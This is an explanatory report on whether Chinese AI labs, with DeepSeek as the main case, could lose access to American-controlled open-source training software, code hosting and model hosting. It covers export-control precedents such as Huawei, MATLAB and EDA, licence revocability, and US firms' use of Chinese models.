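# Could Chinese AI developers be cut off from open-source training software and code hosting?

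## The software used to train a large model, and who controls it

A large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time until the model performs well. Training requires many layers of software, from the code that describes the model to the code that drives each chip. Chinese developers use much the same software as their American competitors, and American companies and foundations write, govern or host most of it. PyTorch, which most laboratories use to define their models, belongs to a foundation in the United States. Microsoft owns GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest site for sharing finished models.

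The US government already limits what China can buy to train large models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Exporters need a licence to send items covered by the EAR to organisations on the BIS Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. Since October 2022 BIS has added compute controls, which restrict exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Whether the government could restrict software too depends a good deal on the kind of software. A Chinese lab stores some of it on its own disks, downloads some from the internet day to day, and runs some on terms set by an American vendor.

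### From source code to accelerator

To train a model, an engineer first describes it in the Python programming language, using a training framework. The framework supplies operations such as matrix multiplication and calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. The usual choice is PyTorch, which Meta created and in 2022 handed to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle do the same job.

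The model then has to be divided, because it does not fit on one accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.3 terabytes, and the NVIDIA H800 chips used to train the model hold 80 gigabytes apiece. Libraries such as Megatron-LM, from NVIDIA, and DeepSpeed, which began at Microsoft, split the work across chips. They can give each chip a different batch of data, a different group of the model's layers, or a slice of every layer. These libraries run on top of the framework. DeepSpeed's installation instructions, for example, have users install PyTorch first, and they list Huawei's Ascend processors among the supported hardware.

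Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. In the simplest arrangement, each of N chips computes a correction to the parameters, g₁ to g_N, and every chip needs the average, (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N, before the next step can start. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. On NVIDIA hardware, a communication library called NCCL usually performs it, and Huawei's counterpart is HCCL.

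Each of these operations runs as a kernel, a small program on the accelerator. Programs use NVIDIA's chips through CUDA, which includes a compiler, mathematical libraries and the interface to the chip's driver. CANN has the same role on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Engineers usually install these components with pip, a tool that downloads them from PyPI, a package registry. They copy other code from GitHub, and after training they may publish the model on Hugging Face.

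| Layer | Usual choice | Owner or governing body | Terms | Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation | Permissive open-source licence | MindSpore (Huawei), PaddlePaddle (Baidu) |
| Splitting work over chips | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | Permissive open-source licences | MindSpeed (Huawei), which adapts Megatron-LM to Ascend |
| Splitting work over chips | DeepSpeed | PyTorch Foundation | Permissive open-source licence | As above, and labs' in-house frameworks |
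| Communication | NCCL | NVIDIA | Permissive open-source licence | HCCL (Huawei) |
| Access to the chip | CUDA | NVIDIA | Proprietary licence agreement | CANN (Huawei), whose source Huawei began opening in 2025 |
| Package registry | PyPI | Python Software Foundation | Terms of service | Copies at Tsinghua University and Alibaba Cloud |
| Code hosting | GitHub | Microsoft | Terms of service | Gitee |
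| Model hosting | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Terms of service | ModelScope (Alibaba) |

The last column shows that an equivalent exists, not how good it is. Some equivalents are also less independent than they look. The Chinese copies of PyPI get all their new packages from PyPI, and MindSpeed builds on NVIDIA's code.

### Three kinds of dependence

A Chinese lab that has downloaded PyTorch's source code can keep using that version even if it is cut off from the project, because it has its own copy and the permissive licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. The lab could still lose later fixes, support for new chips, and a say in the project's decisions. This would become a serious problem only slowly, as its copy became outdated.

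Dependence on a continuing service can become a serious problem within hours, because the operator of a registry or hosting site can close an account or block a country no matter how permissive the licence on the code it stores. Labs that have kept their own copies would lose little except convenience. If a lab's automated systems download packages for each new build, those builds would fail until someone switched them to another source.

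NVIDIA's CUDA, by contrast, is proprietary. Developers can download it for free, but NVIDIA sets the licence terms and withholds the source code of important parts, so outsiders cannot repair those parts or adapt them to another company's chips. A smaller example is NVSHMEM, an NVIDIA library that lets chips read and write each other's memory. DeepSeek's setup guide, *Install NVSHMEM*, refers users to NVIDIA's licence agreement for the terms of use. Installed copies would keep running if NVIDIA changed those terms, but each new generation of chips needs a new version.

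One component can involve all of these dependencies. NCCL's source code is open, but DeepSeek recommends installing it with pip, which downloads it from PyPI by default, and the library is useful only on NVIDIA chips running CUDA. A lab that took over the maintenance of NCCL would still depend on NVIDIA for the chips and CUDA.

The upstream is the original project, from which others copy code and to which they may send changes. A mirror is a regularly updated copy kept on another server. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), a catalogue of the lab's published infrastructure code, is on both GitHub and the Chinese site GitLink, and another host, CNB, has copies of several of DeepSeek's repositories (code collections). A mirror keeps code available if the original website is lost, but it stops receiving updates if the upstream stops publishing or blocks the mirror's operator.

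A fork is a separately maintained version of a project that starts from a copy, and its maintainers must do the original project's work themselves. DeepSeek's inference engine, the software that runs finished models for users, began as a fork of the open-source project vLLM. The fork served DeepSeek's own purposes well enough, but in April 2025 the lab said it would not publish the whole engine. It explained that the code had diverged heavily from vLLM in more than a year of changes and was tied to internal systems, and that its small research team could not spare the people to maintain a large public project. DeepSeek chose instead to contribute separate pieces to existing projects.

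### What DeepSeek wrote and what it took from others

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek has published so much about how it trained the model and writes more of its own infrastructure than most labs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training run used 2,048 H800 chips and a framework called HAI-LLM, which the lab's engineers built "from the ground up". But DeepSeek wrote in its April 2025 statement that its training framework "relies on PyTorch". HAI-LLM therefore does the job that Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed would do at another lab, and it runs on top of PyTorch rather than replacing it.

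DeepSeek's own contribution at that layer was large. Its V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the model's layers contain 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of one) to eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. DeepSeek spread these experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to move between servers. Without a way to overlap the two tasks, the chips would have spent about as long on this communication as on calculation. DeepSeek therefore designed DualPipe, a schedule that feeds data into the chain of layers from both ends and handles one batch's communication while computing another. It also wrote the kernels that move the tokens and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for them.

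DeepSeek also wrote its own lower-level code for the arithmetic. Training in FP8, a one-byte number format, in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations compared with the two-byte format BF16. But the engineers found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up FP8 products. In one test with random matrices, the error reached nearly 2%. They therefore moved the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 elements and applied a separate scaling factor to each small block of numbers. DeepSeek later published its code for this kind of multiplication as DeepGEMM.

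Some of this work was a direct response to the export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's links to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 on the unrestricted version, to comply with regulations. DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, because that method needs fast links, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the lab installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

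DeepSeek relied on fewer tools and techniques from others, but these are harder to do without. Besides PyTorch, the lab used ZeRO, a memory-saving method published by Microsoft researchers and popularised by DeepSpeed. Because ZeRO is a published idea, no one can withdraw it. Zhao and colleagues ran NCCL on the V3 cluster and credited one of its routing features for their network's good performance. They also used an NVIDIA technique that lets the accelerator signal the network card without going through the main processor. Even the lowest-level code that DeepSeek customised for V3 was in PTX, NVIDIA's own instruction language. Writing in PTX bypasses some of CUDA's conveniences but ties the code more closely to NVIDIA's chips.

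DeepSeek was able to write at least one of these components itself, and had already done so for communication. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the lab's account of an earlier cluster of 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, describes HFReduce, a library that did the averaging on the servers' main processors. In tests on 16 to 1,440 chips, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL. The comparison somewhat overstates HFReduce's advantage, because the cluster's AMD processors lacked a feature that NCCL needed to run at full speed. DeepSeek replaced NCCL, an American component, where its unusual hardware made that worthwhile and kept using it elsewhere, including on the same cluster.

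DeepSeek's published code shows the same dependence on outside software. Li, Deng and Liang's instructions for DualPipe list one requirement, PyTorch 2.0 or later. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues' *DeepEP* (2025), the lab's library for moving tokens between experts, now requires more. Its second version uses a new part of NCCL instead of NVSHMEM, and needs at least NCCL 2.30.4 and PyTorch 2.10. A lab that had stopped receiving updates in 2025 could not run this version without modifying it. The new version reduces the number of processing units that communication occupies in V3-style training from 24 to between four and six. The developers thank NVIDIA's NCCL team for its help.

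Chinese developers also supply code to users abroad. DeepSeek publishes *DeepEP* under the permissive MIT licence, and other companies build on it. Teams at Tencent and Ant Group have written optimisations for it, and the American chipmaker AMD has supplied the basis for a version that runs on AMD processors.

### The shift towards Huawei's chips

DeepSeek reduced some of these dependences with its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training framework that builds on V3's and still uses a PyTorch tool, TorchFX, to trace the model's calculations. But DeepGEMM has entirely replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's proprietary library for matrix multiplication, because DeepSeek wanted a token's result to be identical to the last bit wherever the token fell in a batch, and cuBLAS could not guarantee this. The lab also used TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels, to replace most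 of the hundreds of small PyTorch operations the model would otherwise have needed. It tested its new method of overlapping communication and calculation on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips, though the version it published with the model was for CUDA.

Code for Ascend followed on 30 September 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools*). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists TileLang, DeepGEMM and DeepEP among the tools that gained Ascend support. All of them build on CANN, according to *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026). DeepSeek still depends on a vendor's software to use these chips, but the vendor, Huawei, is Chinese. On 1 December DeepSeek added DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

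Running a finished model requires less of the software than training one from scratch. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers an intermediate case, the further training of all the parameters of V4 models on a large Ascend system. A full training run on Ascend is so far only a reported plan. On 3 November 2026, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing industry sources, wrote that DeepSeek would train its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the chip and the year. Such a run would not need CUDA or NCCL, but it could still use PyTorch, which runs on Ascend through an extension that Huawei maintains.

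## The view that Chinese labs could be cut off

Even a lab that moves to Huawei's chips may go on using PyTorch, and so do most of its competitors. The vast majority of organisations that train the most advanced models use the framework, according to Tech.eu's *Pytorch* (2026). Some Chinese scientists and officials consider this dangerous. The case for their view has four steps:

1. Americans control the most important software projects and services.
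2. The US government has made American companies withhold software from Chinese users before.
3. It can change its rules within days.
4. Companies that are unsure of the rules restrict more than the law requires.

If all four hold, a Chinese lab could lose software it needs with little warning, perhaps even if no law clearly required it. The Chinese writers who discuss this danger focus on American control and want to reduce it. Some American politicians want to cut Chinese labs off, and their proposals are part of the evidence that it could happen.

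### Chinese warnings about foreign open source

The worry predates today's large models. Hu and Soo reported in *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* that in 2019 some people in the Chinese industry wanted a popular domestic framework as protection against a "doomsday scenario". The research firm China Policy describes two early warnings in official circles. In 2019 Zhao Guangli, a science reporter, wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, that Meta and Google had built the two dominant frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, so technical leadership and the power to set rules lay outside China. In 2021 Wang Xiaodong, then a department head at the government's National Information Centre, made a more practical argument, which China's state planning agency reposted. He pointed out that GitHub is under US jurisdiction and that China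 has little representation in the Linux Foundation. Sanctions, he warned, could end access to upstream updates overnight, though a lab would feel that loss only gradually.

Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Wu Yanjun, deputy director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the broader claim that China could lose its supply of key software components. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, Wu (2025) listed outside software on which he believed DeepSeek depended, from PyTorch, CUDA and Megatron-LM to everyday tools such as Git, which tracks changes to code, and NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. He wrote that foreign competitors such as Meta control some of the key components, including PyTorch, and that others, such as CUDA, are one company's private property.

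Wu worked from public information, and some details are wrong. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 with the HAI-LLM framework, not Megatron-LM, and Meta had handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022. The second mistake barely affects his argument, because the foundation is also American. A bigger weakness is that he treats PyTorch and CUDA as facing the same risk. NVIDIA can refuse to supply its next version of CUDA to a Chinese customer, but once a new version of PyTorch is public, it is much harder to keep from one country.

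Wu is more persuasive about services. He wrote that nearly all the main Chinese open-source model projects publish on GitHub because it has the most developers and the best tools, and that no Chinese site is comparable. He recommended that projects publish on several platforms at once, and that China train people to maintain the components it most depends on. His institute has been building a complete backup of the world's key open-source software since 2019. He also insisted that he did not want a closed, defensive system.

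Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the argument further in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*, a companion article in the same issue of the Academy's bulletin. They called the country's dependence on foreign open source excessive, observing that even Chinese AI frameworks mostly build on foreign ones and that China has no self-supporting chain of software from the model down to the chip driver. They recalled that GitHub had once restricted developers in Iran and Syria. They also counted it as a risk that most common open-source licences come from American bodies such as the Apache Foundation. This is their weakest point, since writing a standard licence gives a body no control over the projects that adopt it.

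The two articles are not independent, because Wu is an author of both. He also chairs the security committee of the OpenAtom Foundation, China's open-source foundation. Both articles end by recommending more investment in Chinese platforms, which institutions like the authors' own would help build. The authors therefore have a reason to stress the danger, though this does not make their list of dependences less accurate.

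China's leaders speak about software in more general terms. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI software and hardware. In Xinhua's summary, he doesn't mention open source or a cut-off.

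Other policies do name open source. In its 2021 five-year software plan, the industry ministry called for more homegrown open-source projects, as TechRadar's *China set to embrace open source in new software push* reported. In December 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Government set out to build an "autonomous open-source system" in its plan for the city's open-source sector, *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案*. The city wants one or two communities with international influence and more than three million developers by 2027, and expects open source to play a significant part in making supply chains more resilient by 2030. Zhu (2025), in *Shanghai to Launch Global Open-Source Hub*, described the planned platforms as similar to GitHub and as an alternative to American-dominated communities.

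Governments also pursue such policies to create jobs, companies and prestige, so the plans are only indirect evidence that Beijing expects to lose access. According to China Policy, Beijing encourages Chinese developers to take part in the global platforms, which give them free resources and some influence, and treats the domestic ones as a safety net. Gou Husheng, who heads a large state-owned engineering consultancy, argued in *Qiushi* in September 2025 that open cooperation would turn into dependence if China lacked its own core technology, and that closing the door would leave the country a "technology island".

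### American calls for a cut-off

The most sweeping American proposal came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors. In Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he said that American economic superiority required "cutting China off from American ingenuity". His bill would prohibit three things:

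- importing AI technology from China or exporting it there;
- AI research by American companies in China or with Chinese companies;
- American investment in Chinese AI development.

These prohibitions don't mention specific software, and their effect on open source would depend on how the law defined its terms and treated code that anyone can download. Joint work would be easier to stop. NVIDIA's engineers helped DeepSeek with the current version of DeepEP, its library for moving data between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and a ban on research with Chinese companies could plausibly cover that help. The ban on imports could also affect Americans who use DeepEP.

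Long and colleagues cited the bill as a threat and wrote that it would completely sever AI cooperation between the two countries. American critics also took it seriously. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that it risked stifling American innovation and weakening the country's technical lead.

Congress has shown less interest. In April 2025, when the bill was before the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley hoped it would progress after a former Facebook executive told senators that the company had secretly helped China develop AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025). The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us, in its entry *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), still lists the referral to that committee, on the day Hawley introduced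 the bill, as the latest action. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Although a stalled bill is weak evidence that Chinese labs could be cut off, the executive branch can put a company on the Entity List or require licences for more products without a new law. It has used both powers to restrict software.

### What Huawei and two Harbin universities lost

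BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Within four days, Google had suspended all business with the company that involved transferring hardware, software or technical services, except what was publicly available under open-source licences. Oman Observer's *Google suspends business with Huawei* (2019) carried the Reuters report.

The exception let Huawei keep using Android on its phones because Google publishes the core of Android as open source. Fortune (2019) explained that security fixes would still reach Huawei through the public Android project, though more slowly than when Google sends them to phone makers directly. Existing phones also kept the Google Play app store and its malware protection, but new phones came without Google Play, Gmail, YouTube and other Google apps, which need a commercial agreement.

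Huawei had partly anticipated this. In March 2019 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that the Android community had no "legal right to block any company from accessing its open-source license", according to Ada Derana's *Google and Android system cut ties with Huawei after US blacklist*. He was right about the licence, but it did not cover Google's apps, which many buyers outside China considered essential.

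Huawei then developed its own system, HarmonyOS, which China Policy calls the world's third largest mobile operating system. The company survived the loss and became less dependent on Google, but this took several years, and Huawei had a huge home market where Google's apps mattered less.

The case suggests that an Entity List designation would first endanger an AI lab's accounts, commercial agreements and technical support. Google said it would keep providing only the open code. This distinction matches the EAR, which excludes most published software.

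In June 2020, students at two universities in the Chinese city of Harbin lost access to MATLAB, a program that engineers use for calculation and simulation, after the US Commerce Department added the universities to the Entity List. MATLAB belongs to the American company MathWorks and is not open source. In its notice, the department accused Harbin Engineering University of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support Chinese military programmes (Federal Register, 2020). Harbin Institute of Technology learned of the ban only over a weekend and did not know how many students it affected, according to Lew and Xue's *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software*.

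Students told Lew and Xue that they had other options, including open-source tools. Xiang Ligang, who runs a Chinese telecommunications association, predicted that the ban would be briefly inconvenient but have no lasting effect on research. He also said it would force China to develop similar software, according to CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020). Both the students and Xiang treated open or domestic software as the remedy for losing a proprietary product.

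Beihang University in Beijing, another institution on the Entity List, got around the restriction by obtaining MATLAB through third parties in China. The South China Morning Post's *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls* cites the university's tender documents and quotes trade lawyers who called the practice common. If listed universities can get software that is sold under licence, the US government would have even more trouble keeping free downloads from them. The workaround would be much less useful to a large company that needs weekly support from the vendor.

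### Rules that changed within weeks

The strongest evidence that Washington can act quickly on software is a dispute over electronic design automation (EDA), the programs engineers use to lay out and test new chips. In late May 2025, BIS wrote to the three main suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, to say they now needed a licence to export certain EDA software and technology to China.

Such messages are called "is-informed" letters because BIS uses them to inform a particular company that a licence requirement applies to it. BIS does not have to publish a rule first, and outsiders learned much about the letters from the companies' filings to investors. According to Cadence's account of its letter, as summarised by the law firm Kirkland &amp; Ellis (2025), the requirement covered two categories of the American control list, 3D991 for software and 3E991 for technology. It applied whenever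 a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS justified the requirement by citing an "unacceptable risk" that the items would be put to military use.

The letters went much further than the action against the Harbin universities because they covered a whole country instead of named organisations, and civilian as well as military customers.

BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect on 2 July, 40 days after the date of Cadence's letter (23 May) and 34 days after Synopsys (2025) received its own (29 May). Cadence began restoring its customers' access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS rescinds is-informed letter restrictions for chip design, energy companies* (2025). By 3 July, Siemens had already restored access and resumed sales and support in China, according to the company's announcement, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn,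 2025).

The consultancy Trivium China (2025) thought the ban would have been too disruptive to keep and looked like a tactic to move trade talks forward. If so, sudden interruptions whenever relations worsen are a greater concern for Chinese labs than a permanent loss of access. An interruption of five or six weeks would matter little if it only delayed PyTorch updates, but it would matter a good deal if it cut off a service that had no substitute ready.

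Like MATLAB, the withheld products were proprietary. BIS could stop most of the supply by writing to three companies, because only they could deliver the programs, updates and support. NVIDIA's CUDA is the nearest equivalent for AI training. A letter to the PyTorch Foundation would have less effect, because people around the world hold complete copies of its code.

Three months later, on 10 October 2025, President Trump made a larger threat, announcing an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software", both to start on 1 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025). The day before, China had extended its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic products need. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) describes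 these controls as the second round that year.

Trump did not say which software was critical. On 22 October a White House official confirmed that the administration was considering broad restrictions on software, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that "everything is on the table". Bloomberg Government's *US Considers Broad Software Curbs on China, White House Says* (2025) described measures that would stop China from buying a wide range of critical software. That description fits commercial products better than open-source frameworks, which nobody has to buy.

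One version of the plan would have restricted shipments to China, from anywhere in the world, of goods that contained American software or were made with it. According to a Reuters story carried by Profit (2025), these goods could have ranged from laptops to jet engines, though the sources who described the plan warned that it might not go ahead. Such a rule could badly hurt AI labs by making servers and other equipment harder to get, even without restricting access to PyTorch or GitHub.

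The software controls did not take effect on 1 November. The two governments agreed on a one-year truce instead, under which China delayed its October controls. In return, BIS suspended its new Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the list. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a legal alert from the firm Wiley, dates the suspension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

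The Affiliates Rule is not about software, but it matters to labs because it would extend the restrictions on a listed company to any lab the company owned, even if the lab itself was not listed. The rule was suspended, and it took effect again on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

China's government had little reason to relax during the truce. Its legislature approved a new five-year plan in March 2026, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) places in a series of plans with policies meant to make the country self-sufficient in technology. The threat of a cutoff can persuade Beijing to pay for substitutes even if Washington never carries it out.

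### When organisations restrict too much

A lab can lose access that the law permits if the people who provide it are afraid of breaking the law. The best example also comes from May 2019, after BIS listed Huawei. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association incorporated in New York that publishes many of the leading computing journals, told its journals' chief editors to exclude Huawei employees from peer review. A screenshot of the email spread on Chinese social media, and the IEEE confirmed the policy, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*.

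The China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, said it would suspend all dealings with the IEEE. The IEEE asked the US government for clarification and then lifted its restriction on Huawei employees. It said it had only wanted to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*.

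On 2 June 2019, the IEEE replaced its 22 May statement with new guidance (IEEE 2019). Huawei's employees could again edit journals, review papers, speak at open conferences, and vote on the association's business. The guidance relied on exemptions in the EAR for publications and for meetings that the interested public can attend. The IEEE had revised its understanding of the law, which had not changed since the first statement.

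The incentives behind the first decision apply to other organisations too. The IEEE pointed out that violating the EAR can bring large fines or prison, and that even an email or a conversation can count as an export. Until the rules are clear, a cautious lawyer would rather see an association face complaints for being too strict than risk prosecution for being too lenient.

However, we can't tell from one episode how often this happens. That same month, Google had at least as much to lose as the IEEE, but it kept open-source Android available to Huawei from the start. The IEEE also quickly reversed its decision under pressure from a large group of Chinese members whose work it needed. A Chinese lab that contributes a lot to an open-source project might have similar influence, but one that only downloads the code would have less.

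In the IEEE case, Huawei's employees lost a role in an institution, not access to any software. Even the corrected guidance left some limits in place. It allowed them to join technical discussions on mailing lists that were open or had a public archive, but it didn't cover private technical conversations, and the IEEE advised members to consult a lawyer about those. Open-source projects also mix public and private work. Developers usually propose and review changes in the open, but maintainers often discuss unrepaired security flaws in private, and companies may share details of unreleased chips only with selected partners. A cautious project could exclude Chinese engineers from these private conversations while leaving all its published code available to them.

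## The view that open-source software cannot usefully be withheld

Many open-source organisations, developers and policy analysts expect restrictions on open projects to fail, or to hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. They argue that nobody can recall the copies Chinese labs already have, that American companies benefit from developing software with Chinese ones, and that excluding Chinese companies would only push them to build rival software sooner. Each of these claims could be true without the others. The claim about copies rests mainly on the wording of the licences. The other two depend on who contributes what, and on how companies react when a government threatens a shared project.

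### Revoking a licence

An open-source licence lets people copy, change and redistribute a program, which copyright law would otherwise forbid. A Chinese lab's copy of an old release would become unlawful only if the copyright holders withdrew that permission.

DeepSpeed's licence, Apache 2.0, expressly rules out revocation, since every contributor grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". PyTorch's BSD-style licence and the MIT licence of DeepSeek's DeepEP don't mention revocation, so for some of the most important code, whether permission could be withdrawn depends on how courts would interpret that omission.

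The argument that open-source licences can be revoked rests on a general rule of American law that whoever gives a permission can usually withdraw it. In September 2018 some people suggested that Linux contributors who disliked the project's new code of conduct might use this rule to disrupt its licensing. One writer on the developers' mailing list claimed that most courts consider a licence "revocable at will" if it states no duration and does not mention revocation. Raymond (2018), in *Licenses and revocability, in a paragraph or less*, added that developers could sue over misuse that harmed only their reputations. Cowan (2015), in *Companies that encourage license violations*, had taken a similar view of licences in general, though he conceded that an owner might struggle to notify everyone who held a copy.

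In a dispute described on the law blog *Property, intangible*, a company called Nearstar claimed an irrevocable right to use software belonging to Waggoner, one of its partners. Such a licence is irrevocable only if the user gave something of value in return, which lawyers call consideration, and Waggoner's salary did not count. But Nearstar was relying on an implied licence inside one business, whereas PyTorch's licence is in writing and open to everyone.

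The usual answer is that open-source licences do involve an exchange. Kyle Mitchell, an American lawyer who writes about software licences, argued that they nearly always arise from contracts, which one side can't cancel at will (Mitchell, *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, 2023). The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which lawyers read as holding that an open-source developer receives consideration even when no money changes hands. However, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, points out in its licensing guide that the developer in that case wanted the court to find consideration. A court might decide differently if a developer argued the opposite to escape a licence.

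Even without a contract, a court could apply promissory estoppel, which stops people from going back on a promise that others have reasonably relied on. A lab that had spent years building on PyTorch could make a strong case for it. During the Linux controversy, Software Freedom Conservancy had its outside lawyer, Pamela Chestek, write an analysis of revocation for its copyleft guide, according to *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018). The guide concludes that an attempt to revoke the GPLv2, the Linux licence, is very unlikely to succeed. This conclusion applies somewhat less strongly to the BSD and MIT licences, which lack the GPLv2's clause letting users who obey the terms keep their rights.

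Other lawyers reach much the same conclusion about the MIT licence. In August 2025 someone proposed an "Irrevocable MIT License" to the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences. Smith (2025), in *License Review Submission*, objected to a clause covering earlier versions, because a copyright holder can't withdraw the old terms from people who received the software under them.

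Even a win in an American court would achieve little against a Chinese lab. Many companies and individuals own parts of PyTorch's code, and each could revoke permission only for its own part. They would then have to find the copies, which Mitchell thinks is probably impossible, and might have to sue in China. Mitchell wondered whether a large company might someday send a competitor a revocation notice just to delay it, but project owners were not using this tactic when he wrote in 2023.

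### Old releases and future ones

Companies such as MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp changed their software licences only for future work. Anyone could go on using, changing and sharing the earlier versions. Mitchell explains that even when a project puts a new licence on an old release, users can choose either licence.

A lab with a copy of PyTorch 2.10 could therefore keep it, adapt it to Huawei's chips and pass it on, even if the project closed its next version. But the licence would give the lab no right to that next version. As Mitchell points out, no common open licence requires developers to keep working on a project or to publish their next contribution on the same terms.

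Closing future versions to China alone would be difficult. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source forbids discrimination against particular people or groups, so a licence that excluded Chinese users would not qualify. If the project kept its existing licence and only blocked downloads from China, anyone elsewhere could copy and republish the new version without infringing copyright, though export law is a separate question. To stop this, the project would have to restrict everyone, including the American companies that depend on it. This argument is stronger than the one about revocation because it also covers future releases, provided the project stays open.

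### What American companies gain

It is harder to establish how much American companies gain from working with Chinese ones. One measure would be the share of accepted code changes that came from employees of Chinese companies. But this would require matching each author to an employer, and it would count a corrected spelling mistake the same as support for a new chip.

The available figures for RISC-V, an open standard for designing processors, count members, so they show that Chinese organisations want a place in the project but not how much of the standard they wrote. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 12 of the 24 premier members of RISC-V International, which manages the standard, are based in China and nine in the United States. It also found that Americans slightly outnumber the Chinese on the board and in the membership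 as a whole. Warner (2025), a Democratic senator from Virginia, instead put Chinese companies at nearly half of the board.

There is less evidence for PyTorch. Warner named the PyTorch Foundation among several bodies that have accepted leading Chinese companies as members, but gave no numbers for it. The clearest contributions are individual pieces of code that work alongside PyTorch, such as DeepEP, which AMD has helped adapt to its own chips. These few examples aren't enough to tell whether American companies receive as much as they give.

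The benefits of RISC-V's openness are easier to see. CSIS reports that Qualcomm has shipped more than 650 million RISC-V cores and that, as of October 2024, NVIDIA expected to ship a billion, as small controllers inside its products. Neither company has to pay a licence fee to use the standard. In *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, Andrew Huang, who designs and makes electronics, describes how his small business gets tools and designs from the open-source community and contributes its improvements back. But companies could keep many of these benefits if Chinese members were excluded, unless the exclusion split the standard in two.

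American companies depend more visibly on China for open-weight models, which are finished models whose parameters anyone can download. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, found that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives. These are adapted versions that people have uploaded, and many may have few users.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published better evidence of commercial use in November, after a joint investigation with the House's China committee. The two Republican chairmen examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American businesses increasingly adopt Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. They also concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative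 at the price and performance customers want. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on customised Qwen models, handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on servers in the United States, and Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer for them.

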